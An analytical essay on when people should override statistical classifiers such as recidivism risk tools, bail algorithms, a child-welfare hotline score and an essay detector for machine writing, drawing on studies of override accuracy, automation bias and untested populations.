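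Bishop and Trout allow some exceptions. A colleague who built a formula to predict reoffending by people convicted of child sexual abuse admitted that users should always correct it if it gives a dead person more than a zero chance of reoffending. More usefully, their 2005 book distinguishes "grounded" formulas, whose success a theory explains, from "ungrounded" ones. One formula for the extent of prostate cancer uses the patient's age, a blood test, a biopsy and a scan, and doctors understand well why each of these helps, except age. A specialist who has a reliable theory and knows something the formula leaves out can sometimes improve on it. Bishop and Trout expect this advantage to be temporary, since somebody could usually build that knowledge into a better formula.

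Bishop and Trout are much less willing to depart from an ungrounded formula. Their example is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which predicts violent reoffending from 12 items, including age at the offence, trouble at elementary school, and separation from a parent before 16. Its developers worked mainly with violent psychiatric patients at one Canadian institution, but it also proved reliable for non-psychiatric patients and for criminals in the United States. As far as Bishop and Trout knew in 2005, nobody had tested it on violent criminals in India. Should an assessor there use it if there is no time to test it first?

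Bishop and Trout would use the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) in India, for much the same reason that Grove and Meehl gave clinicians. Even if the VRAG does worse in India than in Canada, it may still do better there than unaided human judgment. Bishop and Trout see no reason to assume that judgment will adapt to a new setting and a formula won't, since we don't know why either works where it does. They think the best choice is whichever has been more reliable in similar situations, though it's possible that neither will do better than chance.

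This argument depends largely on the word "analogous". Separation from a parent at 14 might indicate a troubled family in one country and an ordinary boarding school in another, and whether someone has a diagnosis may depend on how often people there see psychiatrists. An Indian psychiatrist who has followed released prisoners for 20 years would also already know the setting. Bishop and Trout could answer that the VRAG has at least been validated in several populations, while the psychiatrist's predictions may never have been checked.

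Their argument also gives much less support to the essay classifier than to the VRAG. They consider a formula suspect, especially an ungrounded one, if it hasn't been tested on a wide variety of groups, and the essay classifier's developers tested it at only one university.

### Rules that are worth following when they are wrong

Bishop and Trout defend following a formula because it is more likely to be right. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why someone might follow a rule even in a case where it gives the wrong result. His example is a minimum driving age of 16, which is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road but also excludes some responsible 15-year-olds and allows some reckless adults to drive. Someone who decides each case on its merits would let a responsible 15-year-old drive, while someone who follows the age limit as a rule, in Schauer's sense,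 would treat it as a reason to refuse her anyway. He also describes a middle course, in which people decide each case on its merits but count the value of having a rule among those merits.

*The Deceptive Nature of Rules* distinguishes "serious" rules, which pre-empt any further thought about what to do, from rules of thumb, which are only information or advice. A classifier's flag is information, not a serious rule, until the college adopts a policy of acting on it.

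A policy against overrides can look irrational, because it requires a teacher to act on a flag even when she knows it is wrong. The best answer is that a dean cannot write an exception that covers only the cases where teachers know a flag is wrong, because it would also cover every case where they merely think so. In the earlier example of a teacher who disagreed with the classifier on 20 essays, the policy would have prevented 13 errors but also blocked 7 correct decisions. The teacher would have found the policy senseless in each of those 7 cases. Schauer calls this the dilemma of authority, in which obedience looks different to those who impose a rule and those who are subject to it.

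He thinks that actual legal systems mostly give rules presumptive force, so that people follow them unless there are strong enough reasons not to. But then somebody has to decide whether the reasons are strong enough, and a rule exists partly to limit how often people make such decisions. A college could ease the problem by listing the facts that justify an exception, such as a witness to the writing or a saved history of drafts. Teachers would then only have to establish that one of those facts was present. No list would be complete, though. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's claim that nobody can exhaustively state the exceptions to a legal rule.

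Schauer also distinguishes exceptions that narrow a rule from those that extend it. A restaurant with a "no dogs" rule might admit a well-behaved guide dog or turn away a bear. Someone who extends the rule to bears seems to claim more authority than someone who relaxes it for the guide dog. Similarly, a teacher who sets aside a flag narrows the college's policy, but one who accuses an unflagged student acts without the policy's support. Schauer warns that this difference depends on how bad we think it is for officials to use power wrongly, compared with wrongly failing to use it.

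All of this supports a strict policy against overrides only where the classifier is more accurate than the people who would override it, and a dean cannot assume this in an untested population.

### Which group a case belongs to

A more basic doubt is whether a group's rate implies anything about one person. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport thought the delinquent would either reoffend or not, and that someone who knew all the causes in his life could predict which. Recht contrasts this with a reply by the epidemiologist Bradford Hill, who wrote in 1952 that if every patient is unique, doctors have no basis for choosing a treatment either, because they too rely on what happened to earlier patients.

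Hill's reply works against anyone who rejects group rates in favour of experience, but it doesn't settle which group to use, a question philosophers call the reference-class problem. The same essay can belong to the group of all flagged essays, the group of flagged essays by second-language writers, and the group of flagged essays handed in an hour after the teacher set the topic. The share of correct flags may differ in each group, and there may be no figures for essays that belong to all three.

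A common answer is to use the narrowest class that has reliable figures, but narrow classes contain few cases. Suppose a teacher learns that four of ten flags on essays by second-language writers were wrong. The true share of wrong flags for this group could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. She has to choose between a precise figure for a group that may be too broad and a vague one for a group that fits better. The vague figure is still useful because it shows how uncertain the share of wrong flags is for these students, which the precise figure does not show.

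Meehl proposed testing hunches by counting how often they come true, which in effect treats a clinician's claims that "this one is different" as a reference class of their own. He wanted reviewers to record their confidence so that someone could do the counting. But a reviewer whose hunches were right 70% of the time at one college has a record only for that college, so their hunches, like the classifier, are untested in a new population.

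### A wrong answer or a meaningless score

Bishop and Trout use "broken leg" for two things. Sometimes they mean a rare fact that outweighs the formula's conclusion, such as Professor Glotz's injury, and sometimes a case that seems to fall outside the range where the formula has proved reliable, such as a prisoner in India. Philosophers would call the first kind of evidence rebutting, because it supports a different answer, and the second undercutting, because it only weakens the link between the score and the truth.

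Before the essay classifier gives a result, the odds that a machine wrote an essay are 0.25. A flag multiplies those odds by 18 (90% ÷ 5%) at the first university, but by only 3.6 (90% ÷ 25%) at the college with plainer writers.

| Situation | Odds that a machine wrote the essay | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Flag works as at the first university | 0.25 × 18 = 4.5 | 82% |
| Flag partly undercut by plain prose | 0.25 × 3.6 = 0.9 | 47% |
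| Flag means nothing | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 20% |
| Flag works, but a fact 100 times as common among wrongly flagged essays rebuts it | 4.5 ÷ 100 = 0.045 | 4% |

Evidence that completely undercuts a flag only returns the teacher to the 20% she would have assumed without it. That is a good reason not to accuse the student, but it doesn't show that the student is innocent. The same evidence also undercuts scores the reviewer likes. If the classifier's output means nothing for these students, the absence of a flag isn't evidence that a student is innocent.

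Undercutting evidence is easy to claim, since every new case differs from the validation sample in some way. The developers may never have tested the classifier on left-handed students, for example, but that is no reason to discount a flag. A difference justifies discounting a flag only if it plausibly changes how the score relates to who wrote the essay. To show that it does, the reviewer needs either measured errors or a mechanism, and a proposed mechanism can sound plausible without good evidence. Bishop and Trout recall that experts once blamed autism on rejection by mothers, on the evidence that parents of autistic children could readily remember times when they had not been accepting of the child. Liang and colleagues' experiment with reworded essays is much better evidence of a mechanism.

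### When everyone in a group looks like an exception

Suppose a teacher at the college sets aside every flag on a second-language writer's essay because the student writes in a second language. That fact is objective enough for a broken-leg exception, but it doesn't qualify because it doesn't make it nearly certain that the student wrote the essay. Second-language writers can also use a machine to write. The fact may still weaken the flag as evidence, but how much depends on the detector, given how widely Park and colleagues' results varied.

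The vendor's average neither refutes nor supports the teacher, because a classifier can do well on average and still fail completely on a small group. At the first university, 40 of the 220 flags were false, so at most 80 flags, or 36%, could belong to a group in which half or more are wrong. The vendor might object that this limit makes so many exceptions impossible. But if second-language writers received only 22 of the 220 flags, all 22 could have been false without contradicting the vendor's figures, and at the college these writers make up nearly the whole population.

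The teacher's reason for overriding the classifier is the same in every case, so it applies to the whole group. By acting on it one essay at a time, she has suspended the classifier for these students without announcing it, while a colleague may still be following every flag. On Schauer's view of rules as a way to allocate power, whoever adopted the policy should decide whether to change it for this group. That could take a year, and students might face false accusations in the meantime. But the teacher doesn't have to prove that each student is innocent. If the college accuses students only when the probability of guilt is above 80%, and flags were correct only 82% of the time even at the first university, a modest reason to distrust flags on these students' essays is enough to stop accusing them on a flag alone.

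The assessor in India has a harder problem if he believes that every prisoner is an exception to the VRAG because its items mean something different there. If he is right, the score tells him nothing, and the only statistic left is the overall rate of violent reoffending, which cannot help him decide whom to release first because it is the same for every prisoner. He could rank the prisoners by his own judgment, but he would need some reason to think that it works better than the score he has rejected. Or he could keep only the items that probably mean the same in India and Canada, such as age at the offence and earlier failures on release. That might well be more sensible than using all 12 items or none, but it would be a new formula, untested in either country.

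## How overrides have fared where the classifier had been tested

Nobody has counted how often an assessor in India would be right to overrule the VRAG. Many North American agencies, though, use risk tools that researchers have tested on the people being scored. These agencies record both the tool's rating and the reviewer's, so researchers can check which better predicted what each person did next.

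### Probation officers and risk scores

In their study of 259,571 people under US federal supervision, Cohen and colleagues found that officers had overridden the PCRA's risk category for 10.6%. About 99% of these overrides moved the person to a higher category. The researchers then checked whether police arrested each person for a new offence within two years. For the people with an override, they calculated the AUC of the original categories and of the officers' adjusted ones:

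| Type of override | People | AUC of original category | AUC of adjusted category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The fall to 0.51 was almost inevitable because officers put 93% of the people with a sex-offence override in the top category, which left little basis for ranking them. The discretionary overrides are a better test of officers' judgment, and there the loss was much smaller.

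Even for discretionary overrides, these AUCs don't show whether the overridden people deserved to move. If officers had moved all of them up by exactly one category, the ranking within that group would have stayed the same, and so would the AUC. To judge whether the moves were deserved, a researcher has to compare these people with those whom officers did not override.

Cohen and colleagues matched overridden people with others of similar age, sex, race, district and PCRA scores. At any given supervision level, people placed there by a discretionary override had about half the others' odds of rearrest. The researchers conclude that officers' fears of higher risk did not come true. But they compared people by their level *after* the override, so someone an officer had moved up to "moderate" was compared with people whose own scores put them there, and who naturally had worse records.

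It is more informative to compare people by their original level. The coefficients in the study's regression imply approximate rearrest rates for the matched people without an override:

| Original PCRA level | Rearrest rate, discretionary override | Rearrest rate, matched people without an override |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | about 6.5% |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | about 17% |
| Moderate | 29.3% | about 27% |
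| High | too few people | about 37% |

On these figures, the people officers picked out were riskier than others at the same level by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points, but each step up the scale corresponds to about 10 points. The officers may have noticed a real difference and reacted far too strongly to it. (The rates in the last column are rough because the published coefficients are rounded and the matching was not exact.) An earlier federal study of 58,524 people, which Cohen and colleagues summarise, similarly found that overridden people reoffended at about the same rate as others in their original category.

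Closer supervision might also have prevented some arrests, which would make a correct override look like a mistake. But the effect would have to be implausibly large. If the people whom officers moved from low to low/moderate really belonged there, supervision must have prevented more than half of the arrests they would otherwise have had. Cohen and colleagues dismiss the possibility for a weaker reason, that the overall rearrest rate was 15% under both the original and the adjusted categories. Those rates had to match because they count the same arrests of the same people.

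### The Canadian studies

Researchers in Canada have mostly found the same pattern with a related family of tools. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, studied 40,539 people in Ontario. Assessors overrode the tool in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised the person's risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less accurately than the original ones. (Wormith received royalties from sales of a related tool, so he had some interest in the scores doing well.)

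In Guay and Parent's *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018), by contrast, the assessors in the Quebec sample lowered the risk level more often than they raised it. They made 237 overrides among 3,646 people, 144 of them downward. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, the AUC among the overridden people fell here too, which suggests that excessive caution is not the only problem with overrides. But Guay and Parent found that upward and downward overrides had different effects, and 237 is a small number from which to draw conclusions about either.

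The evidence against overrides is less clear in studies of young people. Laurier and Guay, in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, found that overrides did not improve accuracy among 597 youths in Quebec. In a study of 11,008 youths in Ohio, overrides reduced accuracy, but by an amount small enough to be due to chance.

| Population | People | Share overridden | Direction | Accuracy after overrides |
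|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal supervision | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% upward | Worse among those overridden |
| Ontario | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% upward | Generally worse |
| Quebec | 3,646 | 6.5% | 61% downward | Worse among those overridden |
| Quebec youths | 597 | 32.5% | 93% upward | No better |
| Ohio youths | 11,008 | 7% | Not given | No significant change |

### When the decision hides the outcome

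People on probation are mostly free to reoffend, so researchers can see whether they do. But if a bail judge detains a defendant until trial, the defendant can't skip his court date or commit a crime on the street, so nobody learns whether he would have. This is called the selective-labels problem.

Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants. Judges released 85 and detained the other 15, and 10 of the 85 went on to miss court or commit a crime. If the algorithm had made the decisions, between 10 and 25 of the 100 could have done so, depending on how the 15 would have behaved. A researcher who left the 15 out would give the algorithm a misconduct rate of 12%, which is too low if the judges had detained the most dangerous people.

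In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) could not observe how detained defendants in a large mid-Atlantic US city would have behaved if released. When they assumed that all of them would have behaved well, and then that all would have behaved badly, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of the city's judges did worse than its algorithm.

The study, which first appeared as a working paper in 2023, covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The city had developed the algorithm on its own defendants and updated it several times. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, earlier arrests and pending charges. It recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Unlike the federal probation officers, the judges often overrode the algorithm to be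 more lenient.

A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores:

difference = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among the same share of defendants with the lowest scores

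A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but wanted to release more or fewer people would have a difference of zero. A positive difference means the judge ranked defendants less accurately than the algorithm did.

The rate for the lowest-scoring defendants is hard to measure, because judges detained some of them. To estimate it, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that defendants get whichever judge is on duty, so judges on comparable shifts see similar people. They worked in four steps:

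1. Take all defendants below a certain score. For each judge, plot the share released against the misconduct rate among the people released.
2. Draw a line through the judges' points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would have no missing outcomes, so the line's height there estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group.
3. Repeat this for other scores and join the results into a curve. The curve gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
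4. Compare each judge with the curve, allowing for chance variation in judges with few cases.

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Even when the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge had gone, and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

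They also estimated that 69% of the judges would have done better by releasing people at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, and it oddly implies that judges detained safer people than they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The extended line gives a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. If both rates are right, the people judges detained would have had a rate of only about 9%. If the true rate for all defendants were one point higher, the rate for detained people would be about 15%, close to the rate for those released.

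The share of judges who beat the algorithm is uncertain too, with a standard error of 6 points, so the true share could be near zero or above 20%. But differences between judges seem to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When they predicted from the earlier half that one judge would do a point worse than another, the gap in the later half averaged about 0.7 points.

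### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups, counting a judge as "high-skill" if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This standard is generous, since a judge with an 80% chance of being worse would qualify. Even so, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points higher.

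A court would have struggled to identify the better judges from their backgrounds. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the high-skill group. Former police officers were the only exception, being 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

The better judges did not override the algorithm less often, either, so an agency that limits the number of overrides would restrict good and bad reviewers equally. Cohen and colleagues mention that tool developers have suggested overriding no more than 10% of scores, or perhaps 2% to 3%. Cohen and colleagues also want fewer overrides, but they warn against a complete ban, because officers might then manipulate the inputs until the tool gave the category they wanted.

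Both groups of judges used the facts in the algorithm in nearly the same way. Angelova and colleagues built models that imitated each group's decisions from those facts alone, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as Goldberg's clinicians had, but the better judges did better than theirs, probably because they made good use of something the algorithm left out.

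The pretrial reports that judges read give some idea of how the better judges differed from the weaker ones. Weaker judges were more inclined to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports contained warnings that did predict it, such as a threat to a victim. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

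Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases. Across all the judges, the extra detentions were mainly of people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing.

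Some of the better judges' success may come from the release conditions they set rather than from prediction. They were 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If these conditions prevented misconduct, a judge who was good at choosing them would look like a good forecaster. A court would still want to keep such a judge, but it might do equally well by letting the algorithm decide whom to release and the judge set the conditions.

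### Whether reviewers were trying to predict at all

Unless the reviewers were trying to predict what the researchers measured, these studies are not evidence that overrides do harm. The federal study measured any arrest for a felony or misdemeanour, so an arrest for shoplifting counted as much as one for rape. An officer might agree that a sex offender is unlikely to be arrested for anything, but think another sexual offence would be so harmful that even a small chance of it justifies close supervision. That would be a sensible reason for an override, but the study would still count the override as a bad prediction.

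Orton's master's thesis on the same Ontario data, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), slightly supports this view. For people convicted of sexual or violent offences, the adjusted levels predicted new sexual offences slightly better than the original levels, though the difference could be due to chance. Such offences are rare enough that a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Of the 1,905 sex offenders whom Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied in Canada, only 3.7%, or about 70 people, committed another sexual offence.

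Concern about severity only partly justifies these overrides. For the same people in Ontario, the overrides made predictions of *violent* reoffending worse, and an officer who cares about severity should care about violence. Over half of the reasons that federal officers gave for discretionary overrides only repeated factors in the PCRA, although an officer who thought a crime would be unusually harmful could have given that as the reason.

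An officer who follows a policy of overriding the tool for a whole type of offence isn't claiming to know anything special about the person. According to Cohen and colleagues, the federal policy on sex offenders rested partly on the unproven idea that a general tool might not work for them. But the original PCRA categories ranked people with sex-offence overrides about as well as those with discretionary ones. Other research has found that the tool does predict rearrest for sex offenders, and that many of them have lower rearrest rates than other people under supervision. The federal system has since changed its policy, and officers now wait for a thorough background investigation before they assign a level.

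The bail study is less open to the objection about other aims, because the law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also tested other aims the judges might have had, and found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among people equally likely to commit misconduct, so the weaker judges weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

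None of these tests rules out the possibility that judges want to avoid blame. If a judge releases someone who then kills, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can identify a detained defendant who would have caused no trouble. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed it is easier to defend. Fear of blame could also explain why probation officers move people up so much more often than down. But protecting the reviewer is not a legitimate purpose of the decision, so this motive would not justify the overrides.

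The probation studies don't show that all overrides are harmful, mainly because they pool the decisions of many officers. If a tenth of the officers improved on the tool and the rest did worse than it, the overall figures could look the same. An agency that banned overrides because of those figures would also lose the good overrides.

### What changes when the classifier is untested

Every tool in these studies could rank people with at least some success, so the poor record of overrides comes mostly from people overruling classifiers that worked.

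The same reviewer's overrides could do much more good when the classifier is worse. Suppose a teacher clears students whose flagged essays "sound like them", and that this impression is twice as common among wrongly flagged essays as among rightly flagged ones. At the first university in the running example, 180 of 220 flags were right, so machines wrote about 69% of the essays she clears. At the college with plainer writers, only 180 of 380 flags were right, so machines wrote about 31% of the essays she clears. If clearing a machine-written essay is as bad as leaving a student's own essay flagged, her overrides do harm at the university and good at the college, even though her judgment is equally good at both. A researcher who studied her only at the university would therefore conclude that she should stop overriding flags, and would miss the good her overrides do at the college.

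Some of the reviewers' weaknesses probably carry over to populations the classifier was never tested on. An officer who counts a drug problem twice will likely do so with any group, and a judge who has just heard about a murder will likely be shaken by it anywhere.

It is less clear whether the better judges' advantage would carry over to an untested population. Some of the facts they used, such as a defendant's mental health, may matter in most places, but the judges might have learned how much weight to give those facts from cases in that city. Angelova and colleagues could tell that these judges were better only because they had outcomes for thousands of defendants. A reviewer in an untested population who claims to be one of the exceptional 10% has no such evidence.

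The bail judges also had little chance to notice anything unusual about a defendant. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video link and usually lasted less than five minutes. A teacher who has worked with a student for a year knows far more about that student, so she might notice exceptions that a bail judge would miss. But she is less likely to find out whether she was right, because she may never learn who wrote a flagged essay she cleared, whereas a judge can learn what a defendant did after release.

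## How overrides have fared where the classifier was faulty or untested

Hardly any studies have looked at reviewers overriding a classifier in a population it had never been tested on and then checked who was right, partly because that check also tests the classifier. Such a study would be the most useful kind for the college with second-language students. Researchers have come close by studying tools used outside the population they were built for, studying a classifier that broke down, and running experiments with deliberately unfamiliar cases.

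### An imported tool and a minority group

Duwe and Rocque compared a local and an imported tool for predicting which sex offenders in Minnesota would reoffend. Duwe and a colleague had built the local tool, the MnSOST-3, from the records of 2,535 sex offenders released from the state's prisons. The imported tool, the Static-99R, is the most popular of its kind in North America and descends from one developed on Canadian and British offenders. Staff had scored 650 people released in 2012 on both tools, and Duwe and Rocque checked which of them police arrested for a new sex offence within four years. The local tool did better on most of the study's six measures, according to Palo Alto University's summary.

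Before each release, a committee could change the risk level that the local tool suggested. Its members included the prison warden, a police officer, a treatment professional, a caseworker and someone from victim services. The committees changed the level in about half the cases. In the 441 cases that Duwe and Rocque compared, the committees' levels predicted rearrest less accurately than the tool's.

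These results rest on only 26 rearrests among 650 people. With so few, an AUC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.11 either way, though comparing two tools on the same people is somewhat more precise. The tools also differed in their items and in how they classified people, so the local tool's advantage may not come entirely from being local. Duwe and Rocque suggest that Minnesota's staff may also have scored it more carefully than the imported one. The committees were overriding the local tool, which suited its population, so their poor record doesn't show whether they would have improved on the Static-99R.

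A Canadian study by Wormith and colleagues (2015) is closer to the question because it looked separately at Aboriginal offenders. Critics have long doubted such tools for this group, and the dispute later reached Canada's Supreme Court in the Ewert case. Overrides lowered accuracy for the study's 1,692 Aboriginal offenders as well as for the 24,758 others. If risk scores mean something different for Aboriginal offenders, assessors should have had their best chance to improve on the scores with that group.

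So even reasonable doubts about a classifier in a particular group don't show that reviewers know how to correct it there. One possible reason is that the assessors' experience had the same gap as the tool's data. Non-Aboriginal offenders outnumbered Aboriginal ones by almost 15 to 1 in this study, so a typical assessor may have learned the job mostly from non-Aboriginal cases.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

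Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether the county should investigate a report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model computes from records such as a family's previous welfare cases and criminal history. If the model rates a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, a flag appears, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

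The county later discovered that faulty database queries had replaced some of the model's inputs with zeros. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low and others too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 11,802 reports. Workers chose to investigate 66% of all flagged reports, but only 57% of those on which the flag should not have appeared.

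The workers handled scores that were too low better. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The investigations mostly supported their choices. Among the investigated families in that range, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

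In 2022 Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova published a fuller analysis under the same main title, using 12,680 reports from before the tool's introduction and 10,946 from after. They compared reports with the same *correct* score, controlling for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that a worker would investigate were about 1.7 times as high as when it was accurate, and the odds that an investigated family received services or had an old case reopened were about 2.8 times as high.

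Wrongly low scores went with more investigations because the fault did not affect families at random. Those whose scores it lowered were riskier than their correct scores suggested, and the workers seem to have recognised this from other information. A worker who heard an alarming call and sent an investigator would have corrected a low score without suspecting it was wrong.

The evidence on wrong flags is weaker, since the later analysis included only 41 of them. If the earlier one had about as many, its figure of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the difference from 66% could easily be chance. The later analysis also gives some reason to think that the flags misled workers. A wrong flag seemed to make an investigation more likely, and the families investigated because of a wrong flag seemed less likely to need services than similar families. Neither result met the researchers'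 standard for significance. Still, the effect is plausible, because getting a supervisor's approval takes effort and a worker with a doubtful case might investigate just to avoid asking.

Fogliato and colleagues also compared the workers with a fully automatic system. After the tool's introduction, workers investigated 62% of reports involving a Black child and 53% of other reports. If the county had automatically investigated the reports with the highest displayed scores, at the same overall rate, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. The workers therefore reduced the gap, although this alone doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate.

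The Allegheny study is the best evidence that reviewers can compensate for a faulty classifier, but that classifier's errors were unusually easy to correct. Workers could still look up the facts about each family in the county's records, and only about 10% of scores were off by more than 5 points. At the college with plainer writers, the classifier's input is correct for every essay but its interpretation is wrong, so a teacher has no correct value to look up.

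### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists describe two opposite ways people misuse a classifier. Automation bias is the tendency to follow its output despite available information that it is wrong. This can lead to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the classifier didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a false flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a classifier after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment.

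De-Arteaga and colleagues review the conditions that favour automation bias and algorithm aversion. Complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely, while having to answer to others for a decision makes it less likely. Aversion grows when people repeatedly see a classifier make the same mistake, and when they can't see how it works. Giving people some control over the classifier's output reduces aversion, and some people will knowingly accept worse predictions in exchange for that control.

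Whether people trust automation too much or too little also seems to depend on the task. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in an aircraft, where somebody could in principle establish the truth at the time. They have mostly found aversion in forecasts of human behaviour, such as who will do well in business school, where even the best predictor is often wrong. If this pattern holds, teachers would be more likely to believe a false flag on an essay, and probation officers to dismiss a sound risk score. But the pattern may partly reflect where researchers chose to look for each bias.

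One person can also accept some mistaken recommendations and discount others. Judges in Maryland sometimes received sentencing recommendations that contained calculation errors. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, a 2012 study of these errors found that judges tended to go along with recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences but to discount those that were mistakenly high.

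Whether either tendency is a fault depends on how accurate the classifier is in that population. A teacher who stops trusting the essay classifier after three false flags is probably overreacting at the first university, where 82% of flags were right. At the college with plainer writers, where 47% were right, the same reaction would be an improvement. A vendor therefore cannot dismiss complaints from an untested population as algorithm aversion, because nobody yet knows how accurate the classifier is there.

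### Experiments with unfamiliar cases

Most experiments on people and AI draw their test cases from the same population as the model's training data. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) deliberately included test cases from outside that population. They trained two models to predict misconduct by defendants, using only data on defendants aged about 25 or over, and tested the models on younger defendants as well. They trained a third model to predict people's professions from longer online biographies, and tested it on short ones as well.

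Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One-sixth of them worked without any help from the model. The table compares their accuracy with the model's:

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
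| Reoffending within two years | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On pretrial release, the model's accuracy fell 13.4 points on the unfamiliar cases and people's fell 5.0. That 8.4-point difference slightly exceeded the model's original lead of 7.5 points, so people were more accurate, though the margin could be due to chance. On reoffending, the model's accuracy fell only 3.9 points more than people's, so the model stayed slightly ahead. On professions, people's accuracy rose on the short biographies while the model's fell, but the model had started 20.6 points ahead and was still much more accurate.

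These drops are probably larger than usual, because Liu and colleagues split the cases to make the model's accuracy fall as much as possible. Even so, people had no clear advantage over the model in any of the three tasks. On the two tasks about defendants, people and models both scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing. An agency in that position would gain little by preferring either, and might do better to look for more information.

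The human participants also did worse on younger defendants, even though they had not spent years judging older ones. Younger defendants may be harder to predict, in which case not all of the models' loss came from unfamiliarity. When an agency's classifier does worse in a new population, the agency's reviewers may also find the new cases harder.

Liu and colleagues expected that people who could see the model's predictions would catch more of its mistakes on unfamiliar cases. In all three tasks, people who received help from the model did worse than the model alone on familiar cases. The gap narrowed on unfamiliar cases, but no group did significantly better than the model, and every group did significantly worse on short biographies.

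In the pretrial task, participants agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young. The same drop appeared among participants who never saw the predictions, whose own guesses matched the model's errors less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at detecting an AI's mistakes on unfamiliar cases, but a drop that appears without seeing the predictions isn't evidence that people can tell when a model is wrong. The result is still useful, because a second opinion helps more when its errors differ from the model's.

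Chiang and Yin tested the same question in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021). According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), their participants relied on the model *more* for cases unlike its training data, where it was less accurate. Liu and colleagues saw a slight version of this with biographies, where one group agreed with the model more often on the short texts. This is probably because short texts give people little information, so they turn to the model, even though it has just as little information.

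More recent studies give no strong reason to expect reviewers to do better. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) gave an AI to experts who look for brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The experts moved anywhere from 10% to 78% of the way toward its answers, and some accepted its false alarms. With its help, they typically did no better than the AI alone at identifying individual awakenings, though they often did better at counting them when they used the AI for quality control. The paper also argues for keeping people involved because they cope better with unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues started with the same expectation, but their results only partly support it.

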